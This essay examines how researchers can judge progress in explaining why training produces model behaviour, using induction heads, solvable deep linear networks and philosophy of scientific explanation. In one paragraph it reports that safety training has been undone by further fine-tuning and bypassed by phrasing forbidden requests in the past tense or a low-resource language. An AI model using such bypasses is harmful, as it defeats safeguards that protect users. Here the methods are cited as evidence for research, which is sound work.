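# How to Judge Progress in Understanding How Training Produces Model Behaviour

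## The question and why it needs standards

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its answers by repeating that step. The rules behind these probabilities come from training, not from a programmer. Training automatically adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. It also gives the program habits that nobody planned. Developers can describe these habits and often suppress them, but they can rarely say why a particular training run produced them. A small research field tries to answer that question by studying training dynamics, the way a model's internal numbers, structure and behaviour change during training. The field has produced explanations for several behaviours,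 but it has no agreed way to tell whether its explanations are getting better.

### How training works

The model's internal numbers are called weights. Each one sets the strength of a connection in a neural network, a mathematical structure that passes data through layers of simple units. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that use the same recipe but different seeds produce different models.

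Training then repeats a short cycle. The model receives a batch of passages, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. Trott, in *How a model got its weights* (2026), gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___", where a good model assigns a high probability to "sugar". The loss expresses the error as a number. For a single token it is

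loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The training software averages the loss over the batch and computes the gradient, which is the set of slopes showing how a small change in each weight would raise or lower that average. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one gradient update. Each update starts from the weights produced by all earlier batches, so the order of the data can matter as well as its content.

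Developers watch the loss fall over a training run, but this average can hide changes that researchers can find by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Trott describes 2024 work in which Tyler Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints of small models with simple tables of word counts. The models' predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words, stages that a single averaged loss curve does not separate.

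Most developers split training into two phases. Pretraining, the longer phase, uses a huge and mostly general body of text. Post-training uses less material, more carefully chosen, to turn the resulting model into a usable assistant. One common post-training step is preference training, which Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the open Olmo models, describes as training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a reward signal scores them, and the updates make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

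### What, how and why

Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and continues with "sat on the mat". This example comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study. We can ask three different questions about it.

The model continues a repeated passage the way the passage went the first time. Anyone with access to the outputs can establish this, but a careful test must rule out other explanations, since the model may simply have seen many sentences about cats on mats. Olsson and colleagues therefore used a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. A model that still completes the repetition is following a general rule: if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, predict B.

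The model computes this with two attention heads, components that let it draw on earlier positions in the text. The first head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "sat" also holds the information that "cat" preceded it. When "cat" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the position with that information and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. In small models, removing induction heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, and they proposed only as a hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of all sizes. That hypothesis is less well supported than the account of literal copying, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025) have since found that a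 different set of heads is responsible when a model picks up a task from a few examples.

Someone could know the circuit in full detail without knowing why training produced these heads. The objective was only to predict the next token. Olsson and colleagues observed that the heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same time as a visible bump in the loss curve. Three years later, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) still judged the behaviour and mechanism to be relatively well understood, but the "when" and "why" to be unclear.

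They investigated both by training small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. No induction heads formed when the model saw 16 tokens of context or fewer. They also varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair of adjacent tokens, while holding batch and context size constant. No heads formed at 30 percent, and above that level more repetition produced stronger heads. These results support a fairly simple answer to the "why" question: text contains repetitions, a model that copies predicts them better, and training builds the copying circuit if enough repetitions fall within the model's context window.

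The "when" turned out to follow a formula. If B is the number of passages in a batch and C the number of tokens in each, the heads appear after roughly

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates, where T is a constant of about 574,000. For batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens this comes to some 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. The formula's values correlated with the observed ones at r = .986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and a check of six configurations with three seeds each gave closely similar results.

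### Stories about finished models

Naomi Saphra, who has worked on training dynamics since her doctorate, says in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that far more research goes into "how" than into "why". Her favourite warning is against assuming that an image classifier needs neurons that respond very strongly to a single class, such as cats, in order to recognise that class. When researchers intervened during training to keep neurons from becoming so selective, performance improved, and the selectivity turned out to be a leftover from early training.

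Saphra had made the same criticism more generally two years earlier in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient that compares the study of finished networks with biology before Darwin. People who see a trait without knowing its history tend to invent a purpose for it, as in the children's story of how the leopard got his spots. A structure inside a network may likewise be vestigial or a side effect of something else, and the final weights alone will not reveal this. Saphra recommends running the same analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work.

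An example from Saphra's own work shows what the remedy can catch. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with many seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently to new data. They could not tell from the final models alone whether each run had become trapped in its own region of possible weights, or whether one cluster consisted of slower runs that would have joined the other given time. Checkpoints showed that the models at the centre of a cluster became more tightly bound to it as training went on, though some other models did cross over to the better cluster. Saphra acknowledges that observing training does not establish causes without experiments, and that some simple claims about a finished model need no history.

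### Success without explanation

A wider form of the complaint dates from 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and used the talk to call the field's practice alchemy. In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017), they explained that they meant a method that gets practical results and did not intend the word as an insult. They wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run more than they wanted new theorems, and complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work".

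Success of this sort can mislead. They observe that practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual training algorithm can fit it to the data. A faster algorithm may then do worse on new data, which makes the usual one seem specially able to learn. They think it only seems so because people have selected networks that suit it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected at once. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but insisted that inventing new methods is a goal in its own right, and that in the history of technology the working device has nearly always come before the theory. The historical claim is hard to dispute, and it has held up, since language models have improved enormously without a theory of their training. But it does not conflict with Rahimi and Recht's request for more effort on justification and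 no less invention.

### Repair after training

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed recent statement, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it for an oral presentation. Saphra is one of its six authors. The title borrows a phrase from film-making for leaving mistakes made on set for the editors to correct. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that when a model misbehaves, developers similarly ask how to train the fault away afterwards and seldom ask how it arose.

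In one of Biderman and colleagues' older examples, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 answered prompts such as "CEO" mostly with white men. OpenAI quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's own tendency unchanged. In another, Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, and after years of failed fixes Google turned off primate recognition altogether. Biderman and colleagues add that safety training applied at the end can be brittle. Researchers have undone it with further training on harmless data, and have bypassed it by phrasing forbidden requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

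A newer case contains both kinds of response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the company's account of why its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage this personality scored answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because later training reused text that the model had written. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for its coding tool the company relied on a prompt instruction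 not to mention goblins.

That investigation gives a useful but incomplete answer to "why" and no answer to "how", because OpenAI doesn't describe what changed inside the network. Its evidence is also weaker than Aoyama and colleagues' because it compares rates and scores without a second training run that differs only in the reward.

Another weakness of repairing a model after training is that it only fixes faults somebody has noticed. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the preference data used to train Olmo 3. Preference training had made the model better in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual examples in which the "preferred" response complied with such a request. It also found that training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters in a pond pass gas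 and kill the fish, which no evaluator would have thought to test for. The work depended on Ai2 publishing its data, training recipes and checkpoints, which few developers of large models do.

### Measuring something that has no score

Most work on language models can measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model. There is no such score for an explanation of why training produced some behaviour. A correct explanation may not improve any benchmark result, and a lucky change to the training recipe can raise scores without explaining anything. Evidence for testing explanations is also scarce. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get to examine more than one training run of a large model. When only one finished model is available, a false explanation can fit it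 as well as a true one.

Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by what an understanding of training would enable people to do. They name three abilities:

- Predicting: to forecast a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
- Intervening: to recognise during a run that it is heading somewhere undesirable, and to redirect it. Developers who saw a model start to memorise private data, for example, could change the data before the memorisation set in.
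- Designing: to fix the wanted properties in advance and construct a procedure that reliably produces them.

They claim that each ability requires the ones before it, which needs to be examined separately. So far only prediction has become routine, mainly for loss, which developers forecast from a model's size and training compute.

*Position* treats the three abilities as signs that a theory is on its way, but the goal is the theory itself, one that explains why training produces the behaviours it does. Someone could forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by searching through enough configurations, without knowing why it worked. The full paper rules out the reading that a field has matured as a science once it can design. A reader could get that impression from the abstract on the ICML website, which carries a slightly different title and presents the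 abilities as a "hierarchy of scientific maturity".

The formula for induction heads shows why the caveat matters. It predicts training successfully by any ordinary measure. But the exponents 0.37 and 0.62 came from a regression, and although Aoyama and colleagues offer an intuition for them (an update that covers more tokens counts for more), they do not derive the values from more basic principles. The runs with altered repetition come closest to explaining why the heads form at all, but altering repetition had no significant effect on the timing, and repetition does not appear in the formula.

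## What it takes to explain a learned behaviour

The formula for induction heads gives the right number of updates but doesn't explain why it is that number. To say what is missing, we need some idea of what counts as a good explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s. Some treat an explanation as a derivation from laws, others as information about causes, a description of working parts, or something a scientist can reason with. They mostly had planets, gases and nerve cells in mind, but we can try applying their accounts to a training run. First we have to settle what needs explaining, because "why does the model do this?" can mean more than one thing.

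### Four questions about one behaviour

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen dealt with the same ambiguity in a 1963 essay, *On Aims and Methods of Ethology*. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from the nest after their chicks hatch. Someone who asks why may want to know what triggers and controls the act in the bird now (its present mechanism), how the behaviour arises during the life of one bird (its development), what good it does (its function), or how the ancestors of gulls came to have it (its evolution). Tinbergen's experiments on these gulls concerned function. They showed that predators found eggs more easily when a broken shell lay close by, but they didn't explain how a young gull comes to behave this way.

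For induction heads, the present mechanism is the two-head copying circuit, the function is to lower the loss on text that repeats itself, and development is the sequence of updates that built the heads. The counterpart of evolution is less clear. A training run resembles the life of one animal, so the closest match may be the history of network designs, in which developers kept what trained well and dropped the rest. Saphra's essay in The Gradient compared training itself with evolution, which is also reasonable because training, like natural selection, keeps changing a structure according to how well it performs.

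The comparison with a gull fails in one important way, because a network's weights change as they do because the change lowers the loss, while a gull doesn't develop its habits by measuring their survival value. Even so, the function of copying, which is to improve the model's predictions, doesn't explain its development. Other abilities would also improve the predictions, and the network acquires many of them much later or never. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to find out why a model developed a behaviour, and not only why it gave some output to some input. This is Tinbergen's developmental question, and an answer has to explain why the behaviour arose at that stage and under those conditions.

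### Laws and their counterexamples

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) gave the account of explanation that most later philosophers start from or attack. It begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury briefly drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. This explanation combines particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water) with general laws of heat, and the drop and the rise follow from the two together.

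Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include a general law that the derivation needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. A prediction differs only in that someone draws the conclusion before the event. They therefore held that an explanation is incomplete unless someone who knew its premises in time could have predicted the event. Blaming a car accident on a burst tyre fails this test, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Many remarks about language models have the same flaw. "The model flatters people because raters liked flattery" names a condition, but no law from which anyone could work out how much flattery to expect.

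It is also difficult to say what makes a regularity a law. The philosopher Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, observes that all the apples in his refrigerator may be yellow, yet a red apple would not turn yellow if he put it there, whereas a law has to hold even in cases that never came up. He also compares two sentences of the same form, that no sphere of gold weighs more than 100,000 kilograms and that no sphere of enriched uranium does. Both may well be true, but only the one about uranium is a law, because a few kilograms of enriched uranium already make a critical mass, while a gold sphere that heavy is possible but nobody has made one.

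Regularities about language models can easily be accidental. Developers copy one another's architectures and draw on similar web text, so every released model may share a trait only because nobody has built a model without it. Aoyama and colleagues' experiment was informative for this reason. They trained models on contexts of 16 tokens, which no developer would choose for a product, and found no induction heads.

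Even with genuine laws, an argument can meet all four requirements and explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the standard cases. We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this explains the shadow. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle of the sun and the same laws, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, we can validly derive that John Jones does not become pregnant from the premises that he is a man who takes birth-control pills and that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't. In a third well-known case, we can derive that a storm is coming from a sharp fall in a barometer's reading and the regularity that storms follow such falls,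 but the falling reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

All three have counterparts in training:

- Anyone who knows the context size and the update at which induction heads appeared can run the formula of Aoyama and colleagues backwards and calculate the batch size. The heads did not determine the batch size; a researcher chose it.
- Suppose that all models with one billion parameters form induction heads when they train on repetitive text with long contexts. A derivation from this regularity would be sound, but the parameter count would play the part of the pills, since Aoyama and colleagues found that size made no significant difference.
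- From the bump in the loss curve one can infer that a model has just become able to complete repeated random sequences. If the new heads produce both the bump and the ability, as Olsson and colleagues proposed, the bump is only a barometer reading.

Salmon argued that explaining an event requires citing its causes, and that a derivation can satisfy Hempel and Oppenheim's criteria without doing so. Hempel wanted to define causes in terms of laws, so appealing to causes without defining them looked to him like replacing one obscure idea with another.

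### Causes, parts and intelligibility

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, James Woodward gave a testable account of causal explanation. He argued that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if certain conditions had been changed by an intervention, which alters the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole. Similarly, holding a barometer's needle still does not prevent a storm.

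On Woodward's account, the induction-head formula explains more than Hempel and Oppenheim's critics might expect. The formula implies that if the batch size were halved, the heads would need about 29 percent more updates to form, which answers a question about what would have happened otherwise. To the extent that the formula rests on runs in which researchers set the batch and context sizes themselves, it explains how the timing depends on these two quantities. It does not cover what would happen under a different training algorithm. Explanation on this account therefore comes in degrees, according to the range of such questions someone can answer.

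A counterfactual account of explanation suits the role of chance in training better than Hempel's does. When laws make an event only probable, Hempel required its explanation to show that the event had a high probability. If a training recipe produces some unwanted behaviour with two random seeds out of ten, then on Hempel's terms the recipe cannot explain the behaviour in those two runs. A rough alternative in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, which draws on Woodward, requires only that the cause and the effect both occurred, that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and that the cause has some chance of producing it on other occasions. The recipe can meet these conditions, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour appeared in those two runs and not in the other eight, since all ten used it. In radioactive decay, as physicists usually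 understand it, there is no further difference to find, but a training run's random choices are on record, so a researcher can investigate which of them mattered.

Showing that one thing causes another doesn't require knowing what happens in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that a clinical trial can establish that a drug cures a disease without showing how the drug works. Since around 1990, a group of philosophers often called the new mechanists have held that explaining an effect means describing those intermediate steps. In the version that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published in 2000, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end. In a nerve cell, the entities include a membrane, ions and channels, and the activities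 include the opening and closing of the channels in a fixed order.

A learned behaviour involves two mechanisms. One operates whenever the finished model runs and consists of attention heads and other components. The other operated during training and consisted of batches of data, gradients and partly formed components that affected one another's growth. Olsson and colleagues' account of induction heads is almost entirely about the mechanism in the finished model.

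Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Craver criticised the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch, because it gave ion channels a role without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Other philosophers reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens gives the example of a shattered window. The exact motion of every molecule affects how the glass breaks but not whether it breaks, so an explanation of why it broke should omit most of that detail. For training, the case for leaving detail out is stronger. We could in principle record every weight after every update of any run. The record would be perfectly accurate, but a reader would still not know why the behaviour arose.

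Nobody could reason with such a log. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it using a theory that is intelligible to them. One test of intelligibility is whether they can see the theory's characteristic consequences in outline without calculating them exactly. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container makes the molecules strike the walls harder, which raises the pressure. Intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills as well as on the theory, and false theories can be very easy to use, so it is a poor test of truth. De Regt does not propose it as one, and he also requires that the explanation fit the evidence and be consistent.

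Explanatory understanding of a learned behaviour means grasping why training produced it, including what would have happened under different conditions. The requirement about different conditions comes from Woodward, and "grasping" allows for de Regt's point that a person must be able to use the explanation. People usually reach this understanding through derivations and mechanisms. We can rarely have all of these together for real language models, but we can for a much simpler network.

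### A network with a solvable training run

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights, but each unit only passes on the sum of its inputs, without the nonlinear step of an ordinary network. With one hidden layer, the output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables) of weights. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the network can't represent anything that a single layer couldn't, but it trains quite differently. For that reason, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a theory of nonlinear networks that builds on this work, describes deep linear networks as a way to study how depth affects learning specifically.

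*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a network that has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties in the training data into separate patterns. One pattern contrasts the two animals with the two plants, and links the animals with being able to move. Another contrasts the canary with the salmon. Each pattern has a singular value s, which measures how strongly it is present in the data. The contrast between animals and plants has a larger s than the one between the canary and the salmon because it accounts for more of the data.

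Saxe and colleagues then made some simplifying assumptions. The inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the learning rate is very small, and the starting weights are lined up with the patterns. Under these conditions the patterns do not interfere with one another, and two numbers are enough to describe each of them: w₁, the strength of its connection from the input to the hidden layer, and w₂, from the hidden layer to the output. The product a = w₁w₂ is the strength with which the network has learned the pattern, and training should bring it to s. The error is proportional to (s − a)². Following its slope downwards gives

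τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

where t is training time and τ is a constant that gets larger as the learning rate gets smaller. Each weight grows at a rate that depends on the other weight. The product rule of calculus then gives the rate of change of a:

τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)

The squares w₁² and w₂² both change at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, so the difference between them never changes. If the two weights start out equal and positive they stay equal, each square is the same as a, and the equation becomes

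τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

To solve it, we put everything that contains a on one side, split 1/[a(s − a)] into (1/s)[1/a + 1/(s − a)], and integrate from the starting value a₀:

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Turned round, this gives the whole course of learning:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The curve is S-shaped. It stays close to zero for a while, climbs steeply and levels off at s. Setting a = s/2 in the formula for t gives the time when the network has learned half the pattern, (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). The table shows this half-time for three values of s. The last column is for a shallow network with a single layer of weights, where the gap between the strength and s shrinks at a constant relative rate.

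| Strength s of the pattern | Deep network, a₀ = 0.001 | Deep network, a₀ = 0.00001 | Shallow network, starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04τ | 1.61τ | 0.69τ |
| 2 | 1.90τ | 3.05τ | 0.69τ |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 5.76τ | 0.69τ |

By the time the deep network has learned half of the pattern with s = 4, it has learned less than one percent of the pattern with s = 1, whereas the shallow network learns both patterns at the same time.

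### What the solution explains

Hempel and Oppenheim would count this as an explanation. The rule for updating the weights serves as the law, the values of s and a₀ are the particular conditions, and the order of learning follows from them. The premises are true of a network that meets the assumptions. We could also run the formula backwards and calculate s from an observed half-time, just as we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. The algebra is valid in both directions, but the backward calculation doesn't explain s, because changing the data changes the timing, whereas delaying the learning of a pattern (by lowering the learning rate, say) leaves the data unchanged.

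The example also meets Woodward's condition over an unusually wide range. If the weaker pattern had been twice as strong (s = 2 instead of 1), the network would have learned half of it at 1.90τ instead of 3.45τ. If the starting weights had been smaller, the network would have learned every pattern later, with longer gaps between them. Without the hidden layer, there would have been hardly any order in which it learned them. A researcher could instead train many such networks and fit a curve to the half-times. The curve could be just as accurate for deep networks like those in the sample, but it would not show that the order disappears when the hidden layer is removed.

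The equations for w₁ and w₂ show the mechanism. Early in training both weights are tiny, and since each grows in proportion to the other, both grow slowly. Growth in one speeds up growth in the other until little error remains. This explains the long plateau and the sudden rise, which look mysterious in a loss curve. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the final strength takes about 2.2τ/s however small the starting weights are, but the plateau before it is longer when they are smaller. If they are small enough, the rise looks abrupt compared with the plateau, even though neither the update rule nor the data changes abruptly.

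De Regt's test is also easy to pass. A reader who understands that the two layers amplify each other, and that a stronger pattern speeds this up, can see without calculation that broad distinctions should be learned before fine ones.

Saxe and colleagues found in their 2018 paper that, partway through training, the deep network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises, then later falls. The network has by then learned what animals have in common but not what separates birds from fish, so learning that a canary can fly also raises its prediction for the salmon. Learning the difference between birds and fish corrects the error, and someone who examined only the finished network would find no trace of it. Saxe and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain why children hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. They also proved that a shallow network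 never makes such errors.

The same paper contains an answer to the question whether a network will learn a category at all. Suppose that members of a category have each of its typical features with probability p, and that the background probability is q. Define

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

where the category covers Kₒ of the Nₒ items and K_f of the N_f features. The network fails to learn the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features gives C of about 1.26, so the network picks it up from the noise. With 30 of each, C is about 0.71 and the category is lost. Few explanations of a behaviour in a language model include the conditions under which it would not have appeared.

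### Simple patterns first in real networks

All of this holds for a network that nobody would use in practice. Saxe and colleagues tested how much the results depend on their assumptions by training networks on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated by a simulated branching process. Linear networks with small random starting weights, rather than specially aligned ones, followed the formula reasonably closely, as did a network with a common nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer. But they warned that this agreement is "likely to be problem dependent", and a test on one task can't rule that out.

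The size of the starting weights matters more in real networks than the table suggests. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe two ways a wide network can learn. In the "rich" regime, its internal representations change during training, and with small starting weights it tends to learn parts of the task one after another. In the "lazy" regime, each weight moves only a little, but together these movements change the output a lot. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers trained the same small network with its output multiplied by 0.1 or by 30. With the smaller factor, the weights grew and turned towards the features of the task. With the larger one, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. So we can't tell from a falling loss whether the deep linear account is the right kind of account for a given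 run.

There is better evidence that networks learn simple things before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias, and Biderman and colleagues summarise several studies of it. Maria Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first use differences between class averages. For images, this is roughly the difference between the average picture of a cat and the average picture of a dog. Networks next use covariances, which describe how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later use relations among three or more inputs. In 2024 Nora Belrose and colleagues extended this to real data by testing networks on data that share only the simple statistics of the real data. During training, a network's loss on these data first falls, while it relies on simple statistics, and then rises as it begins to rely on more complex structure that the data lack.

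Language models go through similar stages. In the word-count comparisons by Chang and colleagues, small models moved from single-word frequencies to longer sequences. James Michaelov and colleagues reported in 2025 that such an order holds across model sizes and architectures. In the same year, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen made some progress towards identifying a mechanism by finding a subnetwork early in training that predicts each token from the one before it.

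These results broadly agree with the deep linear network that simpler patterns are learned first, but they don't confirm its explanation. "Simple" has two different meanings here. In the linear theory, the pattern with the largest singular value is learned first, whereas in the studies by Refinetti, Belrose and their colleagues, it is the pattern that involves the fewest variables at a time. These are often the same pattern, but they don't have to be. The linear theory also can't explain when or why a network goes on to learn relations among three variables, because training a linear network on squared error depends on the data only through correlations between pairs.

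Biderman and colleagues suggest a rival explanation. Training may really favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data, and these happen to be easy to describe with simple statistics, either because of nature or because of how people collect data. If so, part of the explanation for the order of learning lies in the world rather than in the training algorithm. The two explanations imply different results for data whose most frequent patterns are complicated, so experiments that change the training data could distinguish between them.

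The protein-structure prediction system OpenFold seemed to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, its developers found. Predictions from early checkpoints looked like the final three-dimensional structure flattened as faithfully as possible into fewer dimensions. This closely resembles how a linear network learns its strongest patterns first, but the resemblance is not enough to explain the behaviour. Biderman and colleagues list it as an open problem because nobody has shown which theory of simplicity bias it follows from, if any, or whether anyone could have predicted it.

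The derivation does not explain real networks by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, which requires true premises, because its premises are false for those networks. The formula also can't give numerical answers to what-if questions about them, because there is no agreed list of patterns in web text with a value of s for each. The mechanism, in which layers amplify each other's growth and so produce plateaus and sudden rises, can still serve as a hypothesis. Intelligibility carries over best, which is a reason for caution, because the account would be just as easy to think with if it were wrong. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory in general but concede that the solvable nonlinear models each capture one part of learning and that no unified framework has emerged.

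### What counts as progress

Whether the deep linear network was a step forward depends on what we think science should accumulate. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos proposed the best-known standards for choosing between rival theories, which is a different question.

Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that science progresses by solving problems. These may be empirical, such as why a loss curve has a plateau, or conceptual, such as a contradiction between two accepted theories. A theory solves an empirical problem if a statement of the phenomenon follows from it, at least approximately. Laudan did not require the theory to be true, because he thought we could rarely tell whether it was and wanted a measure of progress that scientists could apply. The linear theory made progress on real networks by this measure as soon as it yielded plateaus and an order of learning that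 resemble theirs. The induction-head formula also solves the problem of when the heads will appear.

Alexander Bird objected in a 2007 paper, *What Is Scientific Progress?*, that solving problems with falsehoods is not progress. He holds that science progresses when scientific knowledge accumulates, and that knowledge must be both true and based on good grounds. If a community arrived at true beliefs by luck, through an irrational method, Bird would not call that progress. On this view, the results about linear networks fully count as knowledge about linear networks. The claim that the same reason explains the order in which language models learn doesn't count yet, even if it is true. Bird's standard suits a field in which attractive stories are easy to come up with, but it doesn't distinguish knowing why something is true from knowing that it is true. A large archive of well-confirmed facts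 about individual checkpoints would be the same basic kind of progress as a theory of why the checkpoints differ.

Finnur Dellsén proposed measuring scientific progress by understanding in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016). He argues that learning of a purely coincidental correlation adds to our knowledge but does not help us make sense of the world. He treats Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, as an advance in understanding without a matching gain in knowledge. His account still leaves room for the kind of forecast that Biderman and colleagues object to, one that explains nothing, because he counts it as progress when scientists grasp how to correctly explain *or* predict more aspects of the world than before. On this wording, someone who can reliably forecast when induction heads will form has some understanding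 of them, even without an explanation. The forecaster must grasp how to predict rather than make a lucky guess, and a well-tested regression can supply that grasp.

Dellsén later narrowed the idea in papers from 2020 and 2021, describing understanding as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what a phenomenon depends on and what depends on it. By this definition, the induction-head formula still provides some understanding, because it represents how the timing depends on batch and context size. Someone who extends the first half of a loss curve to guess its end point shows much less understanding, however good the guess, because the end of the curve does not depend on the early part.

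Dellsén's 2016 definition is too broad for the question of why training produces a behaviour, which is the reason to keep the word "explanatory" in "explanatory understanding". Suppose developers could forecast every property of their models from a table of past runs. They would have made progress by Laudan's measure and by Dellsén's 2016 definition, and they would know a great deal in Bird's sense. But they might still not know what to expect from a run unlike any in the table.

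## Which regularities a theory of training should explain

A theory of training does not have to explain everything that happens in a run. Two runs that differ only in their seed end up with different values for practically all of their weights, and hardly anyone wants each value explained. The resulting models may also differ in their biases or in how they treat unfamiliar input, and some of those differences matter a good deal. Researchers have to decide which differences to explain and which to treat as noise. Other sciences face the same choice. Biderman and colleagues give the example of temperature, which a theory can take as a basic quantity or explain as the motion of particles. They complain that AI researchers often choose without noticing, because anyone who studies a behaviour across several seeds has in effect decided that the differences between the seeds are noise.

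### What a researcher agrees to ignore

The random seed is the most familiar source of variation. Thousands of papers have studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words, but most relied on a few released sets of weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argued that such work supports conclusions about a particular model but not necessarily about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 new BERT models with different seeds. Averaging over the 25 shows what the procedure tends to produce, but does not explain why one of them is odd.

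*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained small models from the open Pythia family with new seeds. Each seed changed the starting weights, the data order and even the passages themselves, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into passages. A difference between two runs could therefore come from the weights or from the data. To separate the two, a researcher has to fix one and vary the other. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) gives a small example using image networks that judge whether two objects are the same. The networks started from identical pretrained weights, so only the batching of the examples varied. In the two configurations that generalised best, one or two runs out of five still did much worse than the others on new kinds of image. Five runs are few, but they suggest that data order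 alone can decide the outcome.

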